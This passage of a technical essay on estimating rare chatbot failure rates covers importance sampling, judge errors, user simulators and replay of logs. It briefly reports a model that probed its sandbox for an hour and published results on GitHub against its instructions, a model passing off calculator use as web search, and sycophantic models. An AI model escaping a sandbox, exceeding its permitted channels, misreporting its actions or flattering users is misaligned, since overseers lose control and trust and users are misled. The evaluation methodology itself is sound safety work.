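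Whether the classifier flags these contexts as risky depends on which part of the conversation it scores. The final message is openly harmful, so a classifier that scores that message would flag the conversation, and a tester who kept the real history attached would sample the failure. A classifier that scores only the history would probably miss the conversation.

### Ordinary questions after ordinary histories

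In class B, neither the history nor the final question looks risky. The closest measurements are in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without these histories, and measured how often the advice was too agreeable.

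When the models received a memory profile distilled from the user's history, excessive agreement increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile, but its excessive agreement increased by 25% when it received the conversations themselves. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user (by 15% for Llama and 9% for Gemini).

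Nobody chose these histories because they looked dangerous, so a risk classifier would probably not have selected them. The study is the best evidence here that ordinary contexts can make a model behave worse. But excessive agreement is common and often minor. The study doesn't show how often an ordinary history leads to dangerous advice, and the result for GPT-5.1 suggests the effect doesn't occur in every model.

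In the warfarin example, the assistant makes a different mistake, failing to use something it should remember. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests long-term memory in 18 models, draws only one reply per case when checking for this mistake. It draws three when checking whether memories cause flattery or intrude on unrelated topics, because its designers consider those failures higher-stakes. For a user who takes warfarin, forgetting is the dangerous failure, and if the assistant forgets only occasionally, a single reply will usually not show it.

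### Longer conversations

Testing only the first reply can also hide failures. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves medically. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations, so a tester who scored only first replies would find little more than a third of these unsafe conversations. First replies can also mislead a tester comparing models. One model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that started safely later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

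These conversations look risky from the start because the users announce their plans, but it is harder to predict which follow-up questions will lead to an unsafe answer. After a safe first reply, questions that compared the user with other people led to an unsafe answer in 79.9% of cases, educational questions in 75.5%, and questions about getting the drug from a pharmacy in only 21.5%. A tester who chose follow-ups by how dangerous they sound might well favour the pharmacy questions and undersample the other two types.

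The content of the messages changes from turn to turn, so the rise in unsafe replies doesn't show that length itself is harmful. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safety also declines over longer conversations in which the user keeps pursuing a harmful aim, but doesn't attribute the decline to length alone. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), which used yes-or-no factual questions, the effect of length depended on the model and on what the extra messages contained. When those messages were misleading, Qwen2.5 became less accurate and admitted uncertainty less often as the conversation grew. DeepSeek's accuracy didn't change, and Phi-4's improved with length in every condition.

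Testers therefore cannot reliably find failures just by favouring long conversations. The two safety studies also do not test class B, because their users pursue a dangerous aim throughout.

### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the tests OpenAI had run. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Other test sets covered skills and personality, experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. The test sets and the A/B test gave good results, although some experts felt the model behaved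 slightly oddly. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy.

Unsampled contexts only partly explain why OpenAI missed the sycophancy. Safety tests that concentrate on malicious users can miss an ordinary user who wants reassurance, much as a classifier trained on risky topics misses class B. But the A/B test sampled real use, so it probably included sycophantic replies. It measured whether users liked the model, and users often like flattery, so the weakness was in how OpenAI judged the replies rather than which ones it sampled.

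OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say which long conversations it tested before release, so the post is evidence of the failure, but not that a particular test missed it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Because OpenAI describes these conversations as challenging, the figure doesn't measure reliability in ordinary use.

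A third post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes contexts that resemble class B more closely. OpenAI explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can become dangerous in light of earlier messages or a separate conversation. It tested improved safeguards on conversations that imitated such situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These relative figures don't determine the remaining failure rate, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise in safe responses from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI calls the cases uncommon but gives no rate. The new safeguards are also meant to detect signs of distress or harmful intent, which a user doesn't show by mentioning that she takes warfarin.

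In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a model built to work autonomously on long tasks revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it), found one, and published the results on GitHub. A test that stopped after half an hour could not have recorded this failure. OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new evaluations.

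Ordinary conversations can reveal failures that targeted tests miss. In a milder case, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues later found that replaying ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.1 would have exposed the behaviour before release. This is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. Replay also underestimated the rate for GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns when the rate after release was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the live one.

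### From case reports to a probability

A single confirmed incident proves that a kind of failure exists. To estimate its rate, a tester also needs to know how many conversations took place and what fraction of failures users report. Suppose a developer receives five reports of a failure from 100 million conversations. The rate is 0.05 in 100,000 if users report one failure in ten, and 50 in 100,000 if they report one in 10,000. The reports are therefore consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 1,000, a range that includes class B's rate of 12 in 100,000.

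A company has more reason to publicly explain a failure that its tests missed than to describe the many they caught, so the number of published accounts of missed failures doesn't show what share of failures tests usually miss. All the accounts above also come from one developer.

A random sample of deployment conversations avoids both problems. The tester judges every conversation in the sample and runs the earlier check for known failures on each failure found. In the running example, 100,000 conversations would contain about 20 failures, 12 of them from class B. The estimated share of failures in the missed region would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%, which is rough but precise enough to show that the proposal is unsuitable. If none of the 20 failures came from a region the proposal neglects, the upper limit on the missed share would be about 14%.

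Williams and colleagues have suitable data for this calculation, but they made a different comparison. They tested whether two methods could predict if a type of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. Among 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12. The Challenging Prompts, which had caused failures in earlier models, did so in seven, about as many as guessing would. We would expect this result if many failures occur in contexts unlike those that caused failures before. But the prompts have no importance weights, so they could also predict the wrong direction because they contain the right kinds of failure in the wrong proportions.

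Auditors outside the company can replay public conversations, but few of these are long. Jain and colleagues note that conversations in WildChat, a widely used public collection, average only 2.5 turns. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the predicted failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI also warns in a companion post that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures as current use.

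Replaying private logs can also miss failures. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI say that their replays can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Class B is 24 times more common than that, but the replays might still miss it. They excluded conversations with file attachments, so the sample would not include a user who uploaded a list of her medicines in March. They also tracked only disallowed content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user. Recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin is an honest mistake and probably belongs to neither group, so the developer would have to add a category for dangerous mistakes before a replay could measure class B.

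## How the missed region compares with other sources of error

Some missed failures have causes other than the proposal, so a missed region may not be the main reason to distrust a reweighted failure rate. The table compares the error from a missed region with the other errors.

| Source of error | Does it show in the output? | Usual direction | Do more draws cure it? | Does plain Monte Carlo share it? |
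|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes, in the standard error | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Unstable weights on cases in the sample | Usually, in the effective sample size | Too low, occasionally far too high | Yes, often slowly | No |
| Missed region | No | Too low | Rarely at a realistic size, never if q = 0 | No |
| Judge that overlooks failures | No | Too low | No | Yes |
| Judge that raises false alarms | Sometimes, as a few heavy cases | Too high | No | Yes |
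| Wrong model of users | No | Either | No | Yes |

Under-coverage causes both unstable weights and missed regions, and which one occurs depends on whether any of the neglected failures appear in the sample. If the proposal gave class B a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, 10,000 draws would contain about ten class B failures. The tester would report roughly 20 in 100,000 with a standard error of 4, and the effective sample size among some 4,000 failing draws would be only about 28. The tester could see from these figures that the estimate is poor and draw more samples.

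### A judge that misses one failure in five

Suppose a tester reports a failure rate of 8 in 100,000 from 10,000 draws, using a judge that catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms. The true rate for the kinds of failure in the sample is then 8/0.8, or 10 in 100,000, so the judge's misses lower the estimate by 2 in 100,000. Missing class B lowers it by 12 in 100,000, six times as much. For the judge's misses to lower the estimate by 12 in 100,000 with the same reported rate, the judge would have to overlook 60% of the failures in the sample.

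The judge's mistakes are also easier to find. The judge flagged about 4,000 of the draws. If it overlooked a fifth of the failures, and these have the same weights as the others, about 1,000 of the 6,000 unflagged replies are failures too. A person who reads 100 unflagged replies should find about 17. Reading the sample can't reveal class B, because the sample contains no replies from it.

The risk-tilted proposal reduces the number of conversations a person has to read for this check. In a plain Monte Carlo sample, the overlooked failures would occur in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, so a person would have to read about 50,000 unflagged conversations to expect to find one.

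### False alarms

Judges also make the opposite mistake. Let s be the share of failures that the judge catches and b the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Dobi and colleagues use the standard formula for the rate that such a judge would report on average:

measured rate = s μ + b (1 − μ)

When failures are rare, the false alarm rate b matters more than s, the share of failures the judge catches, because harmless cases far outnumber failures. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false alarm rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the measured rate. In the running example, the true rate is 20 in 100,000, and a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1 harmless case in 10,000 would produce a measured rate of 26 in 100,000. A false alarm rate of 12 in 100,000 would add almost exactly what the missed region takes away, so the tester would report nearly the right rate by accident.

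Reweighting makes false alarms easier to notice. Harmless draws in the running example have a weight of about 1.67, over 8,000 times that of a class A failure, so one false alarm adds about 17 in 100,000 to the estimate. Dobi and colleagues look for estimates that depend on a few heavy cases and send those cases to policy experts. Under this procedure, an expert would also review a class B failure if a tester happened to draw one.

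If the tester knows s and b, the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper, solves the formula for the true rate:

μ = (measured rate − b) / (s − b)

For a measured rate of 8 in 100,000 and s = 0.8, the corrected rate is 10 in 100,000 if the false-alarm rate b is zero, but only about 1.2 in 100,000 if b is 7 in 100,000. The tester therefore has to know b very precisely. Showing that b is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 replies that people have labeled harmless, with no false alarms among them, so it is usually more practical to have people check the flagged replies that have the largest importance weights.

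*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − b is small, and that reusing measured values of s and b for a new chatbot assumes the judge performs equally well on both chatbots.

The human-labelled examples can also miss the same failures as the proposal. If they include only class A failures, the tester may measure s as 80% even when the judge catches no class B failures. Class B makes up 60% of failures in deployment, so the true s is 32%. Dobi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating s and b on cases drawn with the same known probabilities as the main sample. This gives the right average in principle, but like the main estimate, it depends on class B failures appearing in the sample.

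### When the judge accepts a whole type of failure

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in that batch. In an overlapping batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems people found.

The language model used as a judge flagged more problems than these results suggest. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under brand voice. The automatic check didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the scoring categories and the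 software more than the judge's ability to detect bugs. The evidence comes from a single assistant, so the 22% catch rate may not apply to others.

The system was best at catching mistakes visible in one reply, such as answering in the wrong language, and worst at catching those that depend on several turns. In one test, a customer mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. To respond safely, the assistant has to check whether the cart already contains dairy. The judge filed this case under brand voice as well.

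A judge that reads only the last few messages would likewise accept every class B failure, so the tester would count all 120 or so in a million plain draws as safe. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover them either because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it can't correct a measured rate of zero.

### A wrong model of users

An estimate can describe the wrong population even if the proposal and the judge are perfect. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 user simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between simulated and real users. The simulators left out some real behaviours and produced others that real users did not show. Combining two simulators with different strengths brought the result closer to real use. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that testers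 rely on simulators without checking how faithfully they imitate people.

Suppose a simulator produces class B histories a tenth as often as real users do. Plain Monte Carlo with this simulator will converge to 9.2 in 100,000, however many conversations the tester runs. If the simulator produces them three times too often, the result will be 44 in 100,000. A defensive mixture doesn't protect against this error, because its plain draws come from the same simulator. The average weight will still be close to 1, because p and q are consistent with each other even though both are wrong about real users.

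Estimates based on real conversations can also be too low. OpenAI's replay estimate for GPT-5.4, described earlier, used no risk-tilted proposal but was still about 20 times too low, mostly because the replay differed from the live system. The running example's estimate is only 2.5 times too low.

### Is the missed region the main problem?

The best argument for giving the missed region special attention is that it comes from the same beliefs that make importance sampling efficient. A tester who is more confident about where failures occur can concentrate more of the sample there, which improves the reported precision. In the running example, raising the share of class A failures in the sample from 40% to 80% reduces the reported standard error from 0.10 to 0.04 in 100,000, but the estimate is still 12 in 100,000 too low. A developer who compares proposals by their reported standard errors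 will tend to prefer the narrower one.

The direction of the error also matters. Dobi and colleagues treat unexpected rises as suspect until someone checks them, which is sensible when false alarms are the main worry. But a run that misses class B shows no rise to check.

However, a judge that accepts class B and a simulator that rarely produces it also cause silent errors, which may do as much damage or more. These errors affect every method, so they are reasons to distrust estimated failure rates in general. The silent error from a missed region arises because the tester chose importance sampling. Plain Monte Carlo can also draw a sample without class B, but the usual upper limit on the failure rate allows for that.

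Published tests might suggest that unstable weights are the more common problem. In the StrongREJECT experiment of Liu and colleagues, the effective sample sizes were plainly too small. Yang and colleagues show an extreme case with the token "TheNitrome", which has a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. Their repeated estimates were mostly too low, and they were scattered widely enough that anyone who repeated the test would notice.

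But this comparison is biased towards problems that are easy to see. An experimenter can observe unstable weights in any sample, while detecting a missed region requires a good reference probability and failures that the proposal wasn't built to find. Few experiments have had both, so the small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how common missed regions are.

The estimate of 8 in 100,000 correctly gives the rate of class A failures to within about 1%, and a developer could use it to check whether a new safeguard for openly risky topics works. The mistake is calling it the chatbot's failure rate. To label it accurately, the tester has to define the covered failures by a rule that others can apply, such as "failures in conversations that the classifier scores above 0.5". A label like "self-harm failures" is too broad if the proposal seldom produces conversations in which people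 talk about self-harm indirectly.

### How a judge's blind spot gets into the proposal

Judge errors and missed regions are not always separate, because testers often use the judge to build the proposal. Angell and colleagues draw k replies from a random mix of unsafe models, then choose the proposal settings that minimise

−(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) log q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the judge considers the reply harmful and 0 if it doesn't, and w corrects for how the replies were drawn. A harmful reply that the judge accepts has h = 0 and drops out of the sum, so a proposal gets no credit for covering it.

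Suppose a tester builds a proposal from a plain sample of 100,000 logged conversations that contains about 8 class A failures and 12 class B failures. If the judge accepts ibuprofen recommendations, the tester fits the proposal to only the 8 class A failures and discards the 12 from class B, which are most of the useful examples. The tester then makes 10,000 draws from this proposal and reports a failure rate of 8 in 100,000.

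Later, someone reports the warfarin conversation. The tester corrects the judge and reruns it on the 10,000 saved replies, but the estimate stays at 8 in 100,000 because none of those replies belongs to class B. Running the corrected judge on the original plain sample would have raised the estimate to about 20 in 100,000. With importance sampling, the tester also has to rebuild the proposal and draw a new sample.

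Liu and colleagues' experiment with a widened definition of failure is the closest measured example. Lowering the judge's threshold after sampling has the same effect as correcting a judge that was too lenient. In the experiment, the reused estimates from the two tilted methods were about 60% too low. A developer who used Angell and colleagues' method and later lowered the judge's threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 could also get an estimate that is too low from the saved replies.

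The strength of this effect depends on the method. Angell and colleagues use the judge to choose only three settings of the steered model, so it has less influence than if they had trained a whole model on its verdicts. Yang and colleagues train a whole model but use a search signal separate from the judge, so they can make it broader than the judge's definition of failure. The judge still has some influence, because they adjust the training penalty using the weights of the failures it detects.

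### What a report should state

A reader can't detect most of these errors from an estimate and its standard error, but a developer can supply the missing information with fairly little effort. The table shows what a developer might report for the running example with a defensive mixture, where 1,000 of the 10,000 draws come from deployment.

| What to state | Running example | What remains unknown |
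|---|---|---|
| Types of failure covered | 8 in 100,000 on openly risky topics | The rate of all other failures |
| Draws from deployment | 1,000, with no failures outside those topics | Failures too rare to appear in 1,000 draws |
| Upper limit for other failures | About 300 in 100,000 | Failures that the judge accepts |
| Tests on known failures | Weight of 1,200 for the warfarin conversation before mixing | Types that nobody has reported |
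| Human checks of the judge | Results for 100 unflagged replies and the heaviest flagged ones | Types absent from the sample |
| Source of the conversations | Logs from one month, without attachments | Later use and excluded conversations |

The number of deployment draws, m, is the most useful single item because readers can use it to calculate a rough upper limit of 3/m. But that limit applies only to failures that the judge recognises. If the judge catches a share s of failures, the limit rises to 3/(ms), which is 375 in 100,000 when m = 1,000 and s = 0.8. If s is zero, the draws set no limit, so the human checks are as important as the draws.

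Giving the upper limit alongside the estimate also guards against underestimation, the more serious error here. Arief and colleagues define a similar standard, called a relaxed efficiency certificate. Under it, an estimate must have only a small chance, δ, of falling more than a fraction ε below the truth, but it may be too high. They reason that an upper bound matters more than a lower one in safety testing. The limit of 300 in 100,000 gives the same kind of protection without their assumption of monotonicity.

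Existing proposals and practices address some of these sources of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a corrected estimate with a confidence interval, calculated from human-labelled examples. This is a research proposal, not an official requirement, and it addresses the judge but not the choice of test cases. Dobi and colleagues display confidence intervals, effective sample sizes and the share of violations in the sample on their dashboards, and they launch a measurement only after comparing the model's labels with majority votes of three people. These steps help with noise, unstable weights and judge errors, but would not reveal a missed region.

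OpenAI states a limit on how rare a behaviour its replays can measure. This is closer to what a reader needs, because it shows which failures the published rates leave out. A developer using a risk-tilted proposal would have to state one limit for the failures the proposal covers and another for the rest.
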